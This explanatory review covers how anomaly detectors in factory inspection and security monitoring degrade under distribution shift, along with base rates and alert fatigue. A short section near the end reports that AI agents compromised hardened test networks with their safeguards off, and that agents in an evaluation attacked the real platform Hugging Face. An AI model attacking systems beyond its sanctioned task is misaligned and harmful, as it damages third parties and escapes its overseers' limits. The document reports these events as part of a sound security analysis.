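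Baitieva and colleagues then added noise, blur, shadows, and changes of colour and perspective to images from three datasets. PatchCore's average AUC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and those of the other seven detectors fell to between 49% and 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Under the real changes in the blade photographs, PatchCore's AUC fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%. The size of the artificial drop depends on how strongly the researchers distorted the images, so it is a poor estimate of the drop in a particular factory.

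The balance between the two errors also depends on what each one costs, which a later section works out for security alarms.

### Slow change and growing defects

Many changes in a factory take weeks or months. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Weatherly and Lin, 2026) lists worn tools, new batches of material and ageing sensors among the causes. Ageing lamps are another. As these changes build up, a detector with a fixed memory bank rejects more good parts. A tempting fix is to add to the bank every part that the detector passes.

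Suppose a worn tool leaves a burr, or rough edge, whose growth moves one patch by one unit each week. With a fixed bank and a threshold of 3, the agent starts rejecting parts in the fourth week. With an updating bank, each new part is only one unit away from last week's parts, so it always scores 1. After ten weeks the agent still passes every part, although the burr is far beyond anything in the original bank.

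A lamp that dims by one unit a week produces the same scores, but in that case the updating bank is right and the fixed one is wrong. The scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, but photographing a stored reference part every month can. If the photographs get darker, the lamp or camera has changed. If they stay the same while new parts look different, the product has changed.

PatchCore could make the problem worse when it thins out its bank. It picks vectors far from those already picked, so it tends to keep any that show a burr. Its adjustment for unusual stored vectors offers some protection against a single bad part, but hardly any once every part has the burr.

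The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Baitieva and colleagues replaced some of the good training images with defective ones. With 4% of the images replaced, PatchCore's AUC fell from 89.2% to 87.3%, and with 16% it fell to 84.7%. Another detector, SimpleNet, fell from 80.4% to 68.8%. These losses may understate the effect of a burr, because the replacement images contained various defects, whereas a worn tool fills PatchCore's memory bank with many examples of the same one. Human inspectors don't reliably keep defective images out of the training set either. The paper cites a finding that they can miss up to 25% of certain defect types.

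Weatherly and Lin tested detectors that continue to learn. They distorted photographs of magnetic tiles more strongly in each of ten stages, with separate tests for colour, blur and geometry. The detectors received normal images from each stage in turn. Methods designed for continual learning did not consistently beat ordinary detectors that used replay, which means mixing saved examples from earlier stages into later training. Weatherly and Lin's own method, which stores patch vectors by their position in the image, outperformed all the others under colour changes and blur. Under geometric changes, every method did no better than guessing.

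The benchmark doesn't test the danger of the growing burr, because detectors learned only from normal images. It also measures performance on all ten stages after the last stage and averages the results, which rewards detectors for remembering how tiles looked at the start. This memory is useful if the old conditions return, as summer light does, but it has little value after a permanent change and could do harm if a once-normal appearance now indicates a fault.

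### Recalibration from a few good parts

People can reduce the risk by choosing which images a detector learns from. Han and colleagues' method, SPARC, needs at most eight images from the new batch, all showing parts that someone has verified as good. Full retraining, which a later section covers, usually takes more data.

SPARC compares the feature vectors at each position in these images and finds the directions in which they differ. It treats any such difference as irrelevant and removes it. If $f$ is the vector at some position in a new image, $\mu$ is the average of the verified vectors there, and the columns of $V$ are the directions in which those vectors differ, then the corrected vector is

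$$f_{\text{corr}} = f - VV^\top(f-\mu)$$

With $k$ images, there are at most $k-1$ such directions. SPARC applies the same correction to the vectors in the memory bank.

In the invented example, suppose the dim lamp also flickers, so that the middle patch gives (8, 3) for one verified good part and (6, 3) for another. These differ only in brightness, so SPARC sets the brightness at that position to 7 in every image, old or new. The stored vector (12, 2) becomes (7, 2). The good part's distance from it is again 1 and the scratched part's is again 5, as under the old lamp. But the stain differed from normal only in brightness, so the correction erases it and its distance is now 0. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate changes in conditions from the normal variation between parts.

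SPARC doesn't correct a change that all the verified images share unless they also vary in that direction. If the lamp were dim but didn't flicker, both good parts would give (8, 3), so SPARC would find no difference between them and correct nothing. A permanently different lamp might therefore need a new memory bank.

SPARC raised PatchCore's AUC from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the engine blades. (PatchCore started lower here than in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used a different setup.) SPARC raised another detector, SubspaceAD, from 73.6% to 88.1% on the blades, so the benefit depends on the detector as well as the shift. On two benchmarks without deliberate shifts, SPARC's effects were small and mixed. Other correction methods gained less when Han and colleagues gave them the same images, so access to a few new good parts doesn't explain the whole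 improvement. SPARC takes little effort to try if a factory can have someone check eight parts per batch. But that person has to recognise a growing burr, because SPARC could treat differences in its size as irrelevant.

### Separating lighting from defects without new examples

Muhamath's ShiftSplit-AD requires no verified images from the new conditions. It subtracts the nearest stored vector from each patch of a single test image. A change in lighting affects the whole image, so the differences it causes should follow a few common patterns across many patches. A scratch should affect only a few patches. The method separates the common patterns from the differences concentrated in a few patches, then scores only the latter.

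This raised AUC on the engine blades from 67.8% to 72.9%, and statistical resampling of the test images indicates that the overall gain is not due to chance. But for blades struck by foreign objects, AUC fell from 88.9% to 78.0%. On four products from MVTec AD, average AUC fell from the basic detector's 98.9% to 91.3%. When noise was added to those images, the basic detector's AUC barely changed, but ShiftSplit-AD averaged only 89.3%.

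On bottles, ShiftSplit-AD solved the false-positive problem described earlier. After the noise was added, the basic detector rejected every good bottle, while ShiftSplit-AD rejected only 5% at the same threshold. However, Muhamath had used the bottles to design the method, so this result probably overstates how well it works.

Muhamath also measured how many patterns were needed to describe most of the differences in the bottle images. The average was 48 for good bottles with added noise and 43 for defective ones, so the defects followed common patterns at least as much as the noise did. A large defect can spread across a part much as a lamp change does, and a reflection can cover as small an area as a scratch.

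## Security detection when attacks and networks change

Security monitoring differs from factory inspection in three ways. Intruders change their methods in response to detectors, whereas lamps dim and tools wear out however a factory inspects its parts. Every network has its own normal traffic, so a detector that works at one company may misjudge harmless activity at another. New attacks also matter most, because defenders can often stop familiar ones with a fixed rule instead of a model.

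### Two early warnings

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why almost nobody ran machine-learning intrusion detectors on working networks. Researchers had been publishing such detectors for years, and machine learning was doing well at spam filtering and product recommendations. Sommer and Paxson's main answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, but an intrusion detector that learns only from normal traffic has to treat everything else as a possible attack. That works in a closed world, where the training data contains every kind of normal activity, but real networks also produce normal activity that the training data lacks. When someone installs a new program or misconfigures a printer, the detector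 correctly identifies the resulting traffic as unusual, even though it is harmless.

Supervised classifiers avoid this problem by learning from attacks as well, but they are still limited to a closed world, the attacks in their training history. Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for security, and they advised researchers to aim each detector at a narrow kind of activity and to find out why it works before trusting its scores.

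The second warning concerned testing. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued in *TESSERACT* (2019) that many of the published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers, which ranged up to 0.99, were too high. They proposed three rules for a fair test. Every program in the training data must be older than every program in the test data. The malware and the harmless programs must come from the same period, because otherwise a model can score well just by telling old programs from new ones. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps. They applied these rules to three published classifiers, using 129,000 apps from a three-year period, and confirmed that the earlier results were biased.

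### Malware that appears after training

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a classifier made of decision trees on three months of programs from BODMAS, a public collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, and tested it on the next eleven months. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, so it still ranked nearly all malware above nearly all harmless programs. But at a threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless programs, it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

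AUC hardly reacts to a change like this. Suppose that an agent used to flag 10 of 10,000 harmless programs and now flags 62. The 52 extra programs lower AUC only to the extent that they now score above some of the malware. If each of them overtakes a tenth of it, AUC falls by

$$0.0052 \times 0.10 \approx 0.0005$$

although false alarms are six times as common. Canale recommends monitoring the rate of alarms instead of AUC. That also requires no labels, although a rise in alarms could equally mean that there is more malware.

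The malware also changed, with families absent from the training data growing from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The classifier detected 70% to 96% of the malware from these unseen families, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. In the worst case, if detection rates were lowest in the month with the largest share of malware from unseen families, the classifier would miss 5.4% of all malware because of unseen families and 2.5% because of known ones. Less than a fifth of the malware would then account for more than two thirds of the misses.

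The overall detection rate in that worst case would be about 92%. With monthly retraining, the actual rate stayed between 96% and 99.5%. Retraining requires someone to label each month's programs, and it can't help detect a family until examples of it appear.

Harmless software can change as well. In another test, Canale trained models on a different collection of programs, leaving out all harmless ones built with certain developer tools. One model, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. At its usual threshold, it flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools and 29.9% of those built with the unfamiliar ones. It gave 18% of the unfamiliar programs a score above 0.999, so it detected no malware at any threshold strict enough to flag at most 1% of them. MalConv had apparently learned to recognise developer tools as much as malware. A model that used measurements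 of each file's structure still detected 99.2% of the malware.

A larger comparison points the same way. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 detectors of Windows malware on the same data and tested them on programs from five years later. Detectors that used measurements chosen by experts held up better than most deep networks, many of which did well only at first. The researchers summarised each detector's performance $f$ over time as

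$$T(f)=\sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|D|}\,F1_i(f)$$

where $S_i$ is the set of programs from period $i$ and $D$ is the whole test set. Each period counts in proportion to its number of programs, whereas the summary measure in *TESSERACT* gives every month about the same weight. If F1 is 0.9 in a month with 900 programs and 0.5 in the next month with 100, the weighted average is 0.86 and the *TESSERACT* measure is 0.70. Both hide the fact that the detector got much worse, so a buyer should ask for the monthly scores too.

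New harmless software can also make a warning sign useless. Canale simulated a company in which one such sign was a computer running a program it had never run before. The detection system gave less weight to signs that occurred often. When staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the system caught only 5% of attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%.

### Domain names from 2020 to 2025

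Some malware contacts its operators through a long, changing list of computed domain names, so blocking any one name does little. Detectors try to recognise these names by their spelling. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, collected 149 million different malware-generated names and 49 million harmless ones from 2017 to 2025. They trained their own detector, also called DRIFT, and ten others on names from 2017 to 2019, then tested them on each later year without retraining. Four of the detectors had these error rates:

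| | False positives, 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Missed, 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 3.3% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| M-ResNet + B-cos | 4.0% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Endgame | 3.8% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| MIT | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 10.6% |

Both kinds of error increased for all four. The most stable of the eleven detectors was built on the language model Llama 3, but it was also the worst, with close to 20% false positives and 19% misses every year.

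Most of the increase in DRIFT's false positive rate came between 2023 and 2024, when it rose from 4.0% to 8.8%. Lee and colleagues attribute the jump to new naming habits among legitimate websites, but their data also changed. One of their two sources of harmless names closed in 2022, and they collected 1.9 million harmless names in 2024, down from 15.6 million in 2022. The number of malware families in the collection rose from 81 to 148 in 2024, after never growing by more than six a year. That looks more like the archive adding a backlog than a sudden burst of new malware. The slow increase in errors up to 2023 is better evidence of drift.

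New families were again the hardest to detect. DRIFT missed 14.4% of names from the 83 families absent from its training data, and the three other detectors compared missed more. Yearly retraining reduced errors, but models trained on data from 2023 also got worse within a year or two. That decline includes the suspicious jump in 2024.

The test behind the 9.7% false positive rate counts every name once, but people make most of their visits to a small number of well-known sites. A system that blocks websites automatically could therefore block a much smaller share of harmless visits than 9.7%.

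### Backbone traffic ten years later

In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) tested detectors on real traffic from a link between Japan and the United States. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.90 when they trained and tested it on traffic from January 2021. When they trained it on traffic from January 2011, its AUC on the 2021 traffic was 0.61, not far above guessing. A neural network's AUC fell less with the older training data, from 0.89 to 0.79.

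However, nobody knows which of these flows were attacks. The labels come from a statistical method that combines the alarms of four automatic detectors. The test therefore measures how well a model trained on what those detectors flagged in 2011 can predict what they flagged in 2021. The published scores also imply that about three quarters of the flows in the 2021 sample were labeled anomalous, which can't be close to the share of attacks on an ordinary link. The results show that old training data became much less useful, but they don't show how many attacks an old model would miss.

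### From one network to another

CIC-IDS2017, the five-day dataset from earlier sections, has a successor called CIC-IDS2018. Its creators used largely the same attack tools on a different laboratory network. Campos trained three kinds of model on each dataset and tested them on the other. The false positive rates below follow from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless flows that the model passes):

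| | 2017 to 2018: detection rate | False positive rate | 2018 to 2017: detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 68.3% | 10.9% | 40.1% | 8.5% |
| XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% | 29.5% | 20.9% |
| AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7.1% | 63.3% | 32.1% |

The random forest's alarms on the 2018 data were right 90% of the time, but only because attacks made up 58% of the test flows. Attacks are far rarer on a working network, so most of the model's alarms there would be false.

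Campos concludes that models struggle to adapt to even modest changes in conditions. The table alone doesn't show that the new network caused the difficulty, because the attack campaigns are also new. Campos's other test, which held out whole campaigns within one dataset, helps separate the two effects. On the 2018 data, the best model in that test detected 68.6% of attacks with a false positive rate of 14%. The random forest trained on 2017 data did about as well without any training on the 2018 network. On the 2017 data, the best model in the campaign test detected 47% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.8%. The three models trained on 2018 data had false positive rates three to eleven times as high, and two of them also detected a smaller share of attacks.

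This comparison is rough because some held-out campaigns were the only examples of their attack type, which made that test harder. Still, much of the loss in detection seems to come from new campaigns. The clearest effect of a new network is more false alarms in one of the two directions, as expected from Sommer and Paxson's argument about normal traffic.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) repeated the transfer with a dozen inputs that mostly describe how varied a flow's packets are. Their model trained on the 2017 data detected 6.4% of attacks in the 2018 data. The model trained on the 2018 data detected 49% of attacks in the 2017 data and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless flows.

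Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, found that one reason detectors fail to transfer is that they rely on patterns of port use that differ between networks. They trained small models on traffic from industrial devices and tested them on two other networks. One input was the port, a number that directs traffic to a particular service on a computer. A model can score well by memorising which ports attackers used in its training data, so the researchers replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories. The two best models then relied on the categories instead. The most influential category was 96 times as common among attacks in the training data as among attacks on one of the new networks, and 435 times as common as on the other.

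Hakim and colleagues also tested each network twice, once with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases and once with the natural proportions. Changing the proportions could reverse which of the two networks looked harder. A claim that a detector "transfers better" to one network than another may therefore depend on how the researchers sampled the test data.

### New types of attack

Bouke and colleagues also trained models on the Monday-to-Thursday traffic in CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on Friday's. Friday's attacks were mainly DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many computers, and port scans, which probe a computer for open services. The best model, a random forest, missed 72% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.06% of harmless flows, so its false alarm rate would not have revealed the problem.

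The schedule of attacks, not the passage of a day, caused this failure, as in Moczkodan and Ragab's dated test on the same dataset. Another model, LightGBM, detected 18% of flows from the DDoS flood, 0.1% of those from port scans and none of the 329 from infected computers controlled by an attacker. When the researchers shuffled the days together, it detected 99.8% of attacks.

LightGBM still ranked the Friday traffic fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86. The researchers replayed the whole day in 20 consecutive windows. In six of these, attacks made up between 46% and 99% of the flows and the model flagged at most 0.5% of them, although its AUC was between 0.68 and 0.96. Most attacks scored higher than most harmless flows, but nearly all of them scored below the threshold. (Bouke and colleagues identify these windows as the DDoS flood. They were more likely the port scans, which LightGBM almost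 never detected and which the dataset's creators ran before the flood.)

A lower threshold would have caught more of these attacks, but knowing how much lower to set it would have required labelled examples of them. A second way of choosing the threshold from the training data didn't help.

In a stricter test, the training data excluded two attack types, and the test data contained only those types and harmless traffic. The models detected none of the 159 attack flows. Every model still had an F1 score above 0.97 when averaged over all flows, because 99.9% of them were harmless. The sample is small and contains only two types of attack, so it doesn't prove that classifiers always miss new ones. The malware classifier in the BODMAS test detected at least 70% of malware from unseen families. New malware often shares structure with old malware, while a port scan has little in common with a password-guessing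 attack.

Hand-written rules have the same weakness. Canale wrote ten of the simulated company's 26 attack types only after tuning the detection rules. The rules found 85% of attacks of the earlier types but 22% of attacks of the later types. The detection rate of a method that combines weak signals from linked accounts and computers fell from 97% to 30%. A company that replaced its models with rules would therefore still have the problem, though it might see more easily what its rules cover.

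### A water plant after two and four years

New types of attack shouldn't especially disadvantage a one-class detector, but changes in normal behaviour can. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tested such a detector on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security experiments.

The detector learns how the plant's sensors, pumps and valves normally behave together. Every ten seconds it predicts the readings, and its average error is the score $s_t$. The alarm depends on how suddenly the score rises:

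$$c_t=\max(0,\;s_t-s_{t-1})$$

The researchers calculated $c_t$ for a separate period of normal operation and set the threshold so that 0.1% of the values exceeded it. With 360 scores an hour, this gives about one false alarm every three hours, as long as the distribution during normal operation stays the same.

The detector found 20 of 41 attacks in data from 2015. A second version, which used network traffic instead of sensor readings, found 22. But when the researchers applied the sensor version to normal data from 2017, its false positive rate rose to about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour. The same few sensors repeatedly triggered these alarms.

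Koistinen and colleagues then used the 2017 data to try two repairs, either retraining the model or keeping the old model and recalculating only the threshold. Both repairs kept the false positive rate at its target on data from 2019, but the sensor version no longer detected attacks effectively, and the network version found only 2 of 6.

Recalculating the threshold fixes the false positive rate almost by definition, because it sets the threshold above nearly all of the new normal scores. It does not raise the scores of attacks, so if normal operation has become more erratic, the new threshold may miss attacks that the old one would have caught. The factory with the dim lamp had the same problem when it raised its threshold and let a stained part through.

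Two out of six is weak evidence that detection got worse, though. The network version found 54% of attacks in 2015, and at that rate it would find two or fewer out of six about 27% of the time. The total is also uncertain, because the paper's overview of the data lists five or ten attacks for that four-hour session, depending on the type of data. The result does show that a false positive rate back on target is no evidence that a detector can still find attacks.

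### The limits of laboratory traffic

Most of these network tests use traffic that researchers generated in a laboratory. The researchers therefore know reliably when each attack took place, but the traffic also contains accidental clues. An earlier audit that Bouke and colleagues cite found that a single measurement, such as a flow duration of zero, can identify some attack types in CIC-IDS2017. In another laboratory dataset, UNSW-NB15, Bouke and colleagues separated attacks from harmless traffic with an AUC of 0.989 using only a counter that limits how far a packet can travel.

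Campos noticed that a model detected many cross-site scripting attacks in CIC-IDS2018. People normally recognise these attacks by suspicious text in a web request, but the dataset doesn't contain that text. Campos suspects the model had learned to recognise the tool or setup that produced the attacks.

Accidental clues raise a model's score on its own dataset, and they disappear when the network or the attack tool changes. Part of the fall from over 99% detection to 40% or less may therefore come from losing these clues rather than from losing a real ability to detect attacks. The tests are strong evidence that near-perfect benchmark scores don't carry over to new conditions, but they don't reliably show how far detection would fall if a company trained a detector on its own traffic and then its network changed.

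Real traffic with known attacks is rare. One example is a set of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which covers 58 days and more than a billion events. During that time, a red team (security staff acting as attackers) carried out and recorded intrusions. Canale ran several detection systems on these records with a limit of ten false positives a day, and the systems detected red-team activity only once. Canale designed them to combine many kinds of record, so having only one put them at a disadvantage. But many companies also have incomplete records, and the result is far worse than datasets made in a laboratory would lead a buyer to expect.

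### Intrusions run by AI agents

Nearly all the attack data in these tests predate AI agents that can carry out intrusions by themselves. These agents are language models that plan their own steps and use software tools.

The UK AI Security Institute tests what such agents can do on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, and both models did original security research. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup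 error gave them more initial access than intended.

AI agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack.

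If these events mean that intrusions take fewer resources, attacks will probably become more common. As long as the attacks look the same as before, this would be a label shift, which a detector could handle fairly well. Original security research is more worrying because it can produce types of attack that are absent from all training data, and it may produce them faster than a security team can label examples and retrain its models.

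How often detectors would catch an AI-run intrusion is still unknown. The institute's network had no active defenders, so its results show that the models can break in but not whether they can avoid detection.

Normal traffic is changing too, because companies use AI agents for ordinary work. A one-class detector trained only on human activity may flag an agent as an intruder when it opens hundreds of files in a minute to prepare a report.

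## Rare attacks, false alarms and alert fatigue

Many security teams have people review their detectors' alarms because automatic blocking can interrupt legitimate business. These teams stop an attack only if the detector flags it and someone acts on the alarm. If a distribution shift only adds false alarms, the detector still flags as many attacks as before, but the team can miss most of them among the extra alarms.

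### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. If $\pi$ is the base rate of attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) calculated how the rarity of attacks affects a detector's precision. He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that flagged all 20 and only 0.001% of the harmless records would have a precision of about 67%. If it flagged 0.1% of the harmless records instead, its precision would be about 2%.

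Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. The same formula written as odds shows why:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 100, while raising the detection rate from 70% to the maximum of 100% multiplies them by only 1.4.

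The number of false alarms also depends on what is counted as an event. Axelsson grouped every ten records into one event, so a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 if the rate applies to single records. A vendor's false positive rate is hard to interpret unless the buyer knows what the vendor counted. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that people in the field still did not clearly understand how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

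### A fixed number of reviews a day

Take an invented company whose network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff can review 1,000 alarms a day. They choose these at random and recognise every real attack they review. Then a shift raises the false positive rate to 0.62%, the rate that Canale's malware classifier reached in one month:

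| Per day | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 6,200 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 0.15% |
| Share of alarms reviewed | 99% | 16% |
| Attacks caught | 9.4 | 1.5 |

The figures are illustrative, and Canale's rate was for computer programs, not network events. But they show how a team can go from catching about nine attacks a day to catching one or two. The detector still flags as many attacks as before, so measuring its detection rate would not reveal the problem. The company would need about six times as many reviewers to catch about nine attacks a day again.

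Precision in a working security operations centre can be even lower. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. According to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, only about 0.01% of that centre's daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. The rate for the invented company after the shift was about one in 650.

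### What staff call a false alarm

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate for one centre. Many of the alarms counted in such figures are what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the detection rule worked as its author intended but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that sends database commands such as "drop table" through a website.

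Distribution shift can come from a change in the organisation, which can turn a useful rule into a source of benign triggers. At one security centre, staff investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, who sat next to them and knew nothing about it. They eventually found that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Elsewhere, analysts investigated heavy traffic to an outside company before learning that their customer had just bought it. The detectors had no input that recorded these changes.

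Most of this evidence concerns hand-written rules, since only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools. The base-rate arithmetic applies to both, but the interviews can't show which produces more false alarms.

Published false-positive rates are also hard to compare because definitions differ. Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* cites a report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia in which 46% of alerts were false positives. Vectra and Microsoft both sell security products. The gap between 46% and 99% could come from different detectors or only from different rules for counting benign triggers.

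### Reasons for missing a real alarm

Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention people pay to alarms when they receive too many, most of them false. The example of the invented company assumes no alert fatigue. Its reviewers judge every alarm they check correctly, and they miss eight attacks a day only because they lack the time to check them all.

People can also ignore alarms because they distrust the detector, even when they aren't tired. In Axelsson's example, a false positive rate of 0.1% per event produces about 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones. Staff could check them all, but Axelsson expected them to learn to ignore every alarm because so few were real. He based this on studies of power stations, mills and ships, where operators seemed to lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. He found no experiments on security staff.

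Finally, people tend to overlook rare things, even when no detector has ever given them a false alarm. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue in a way that combines several of these problems. In their definition, it occurs when the share of uninvestigated alerts, the false positive rate or the loss of decision quality exceeds what a centre can tolerate. They measure the last of these as

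$$\Delta Q(t)=Q(0)-Q(t)$$

where $Q(t)$ is an analyst's accuracy after $t$ hours of a shift. Only this third quantity measures a decline in a person's performance. A large share of uninvestigated alerts can simply mean that the centre has too few staff. The false positive rate, which in this definition is the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, can be high even among well-rested analysts if they lack experience.

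The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss attacks and how many they miss for each reason. More reviewers would solve a lack of time, but precision would stay at 0.15%, so each reviewer would have just as much reason to distrust the detector. If the invented company's reviewers also dismissed 30% of the real attacks they looked at, they would catch 6.6 attacks a day before the shift and 1.1 after it. Most of the loss after the shift would still come from alarms that nobody opened.

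### What security staff report

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. That is more than 5,000 alerts per analyst, or one every six seconds of an eight-hour day. (Software combines many of these alerts before anyone sees them, so the number that people review is smaller.)

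In the interviews, one analyst had little respect for alarms from tools that didn't explain them, and another said it was impossible to confirm whether anything bad had happened without seeing the underlying data. Analysts had more respect for alarms that combined evidence from several sources, especially when they had written the rules themselves.

Evidence for fatigue itself is weaker. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that checking alarms can cause burnout and eventually desensitisation, but they asked people about their work and did not measure attention. They recruited respondents through existing contacts, and most worked for security firms. They also note that Kokulu and colleagues found in an earlier interview study that staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Workplace incentives may also cause missed attacks, since some centres judge analysts by how many cases they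 close.

Other surveys provide less evidence than their number suggests. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports that hundreds of security professionals blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats, but the survey came from Vectra, which sells a competing way to detect attacks. According to Ndichu and colleagues, a frequently cited 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues reviews the literature rather than surveying staff.

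Direct tests of analysts are rare. *Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that there were few quantitative experiments, partly because security staff are hard to recruit, and provided a platform and a set of alarms for running more. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly.

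The base-rate problem applies to people too, even at that respectable accuracy. Suppose the invented company's reviewers correctly classified 83% of real attacks and 83% of false alarms. Before the shift, they would pass on about 8 attacks and 168 false alarms a day to whoever investigates further, a precision of just over 4%. The study does not show how much of the 17% error was due to fatigue, because it did not compare tired staff with rested ones.

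### The Target breach

In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had bought a $1.6 million malware detector from the security company FireEye some months earlier. When the detector raised an alarm, Target's security staff in Bangalore alerted their colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off.

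The case fits several explanations equally well, although people often cite it as an example of alert fatigue. The staff in Bangalore were paying attention. Those in Minneapolis may have been tired of false alarms, distrusted a new product, been too busy, or misjudged this particular alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the alarm might have met with scepticism. The breach does show that a correct alarm is not enough to stop an attack, and that distrust of automatic responses can remove the protection they would have given.

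### Experiments on rare targets

The low-prevalence effect has much better experimental support. In a typical study, people look through many images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, and researchers vary how often one appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

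*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gathers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It describes earlier studies in which the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. An agent similarly flags less when its threshold rises.

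Responding less readily to a warning sign when threats are rare is partly sensible. Suppose a suspicious shadow appears in 80% of bags with a weapon and 8% of bags without one. If half of all bags contain a weapon, a bag with the shadow has a 91% chance of containing one. If only 1% do, the chance is 9%. A screener who is less quick to act on the shadow in the second case is using the base rate correctly, although a missed weapon may be serious enough to justify a search anyway.

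Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four searches, they asked people whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If this is right, people miss rare targets in large part because rarity makes them bored, which brings the effect closer to alert fatigue. But the measure relied on self-reports, and a single experiment with letters isn't enough to overturn the older explanation.

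None of these experiments shows how many attacks security analysts miss. Investigating an alarm can involve several logs and take much longer than glancing at an image. Analysts also get different feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. Rarity made them more cautious about reporting a target only when they were told whether each answer was right. An analyst may hear from a customer that an alarm was harmless, but may never learn about an attack that nobody noticed. Still, real attacks are much rarer among alarms than targets were in most of these experiments, so I expect rarity to have some similar effect on analysts.

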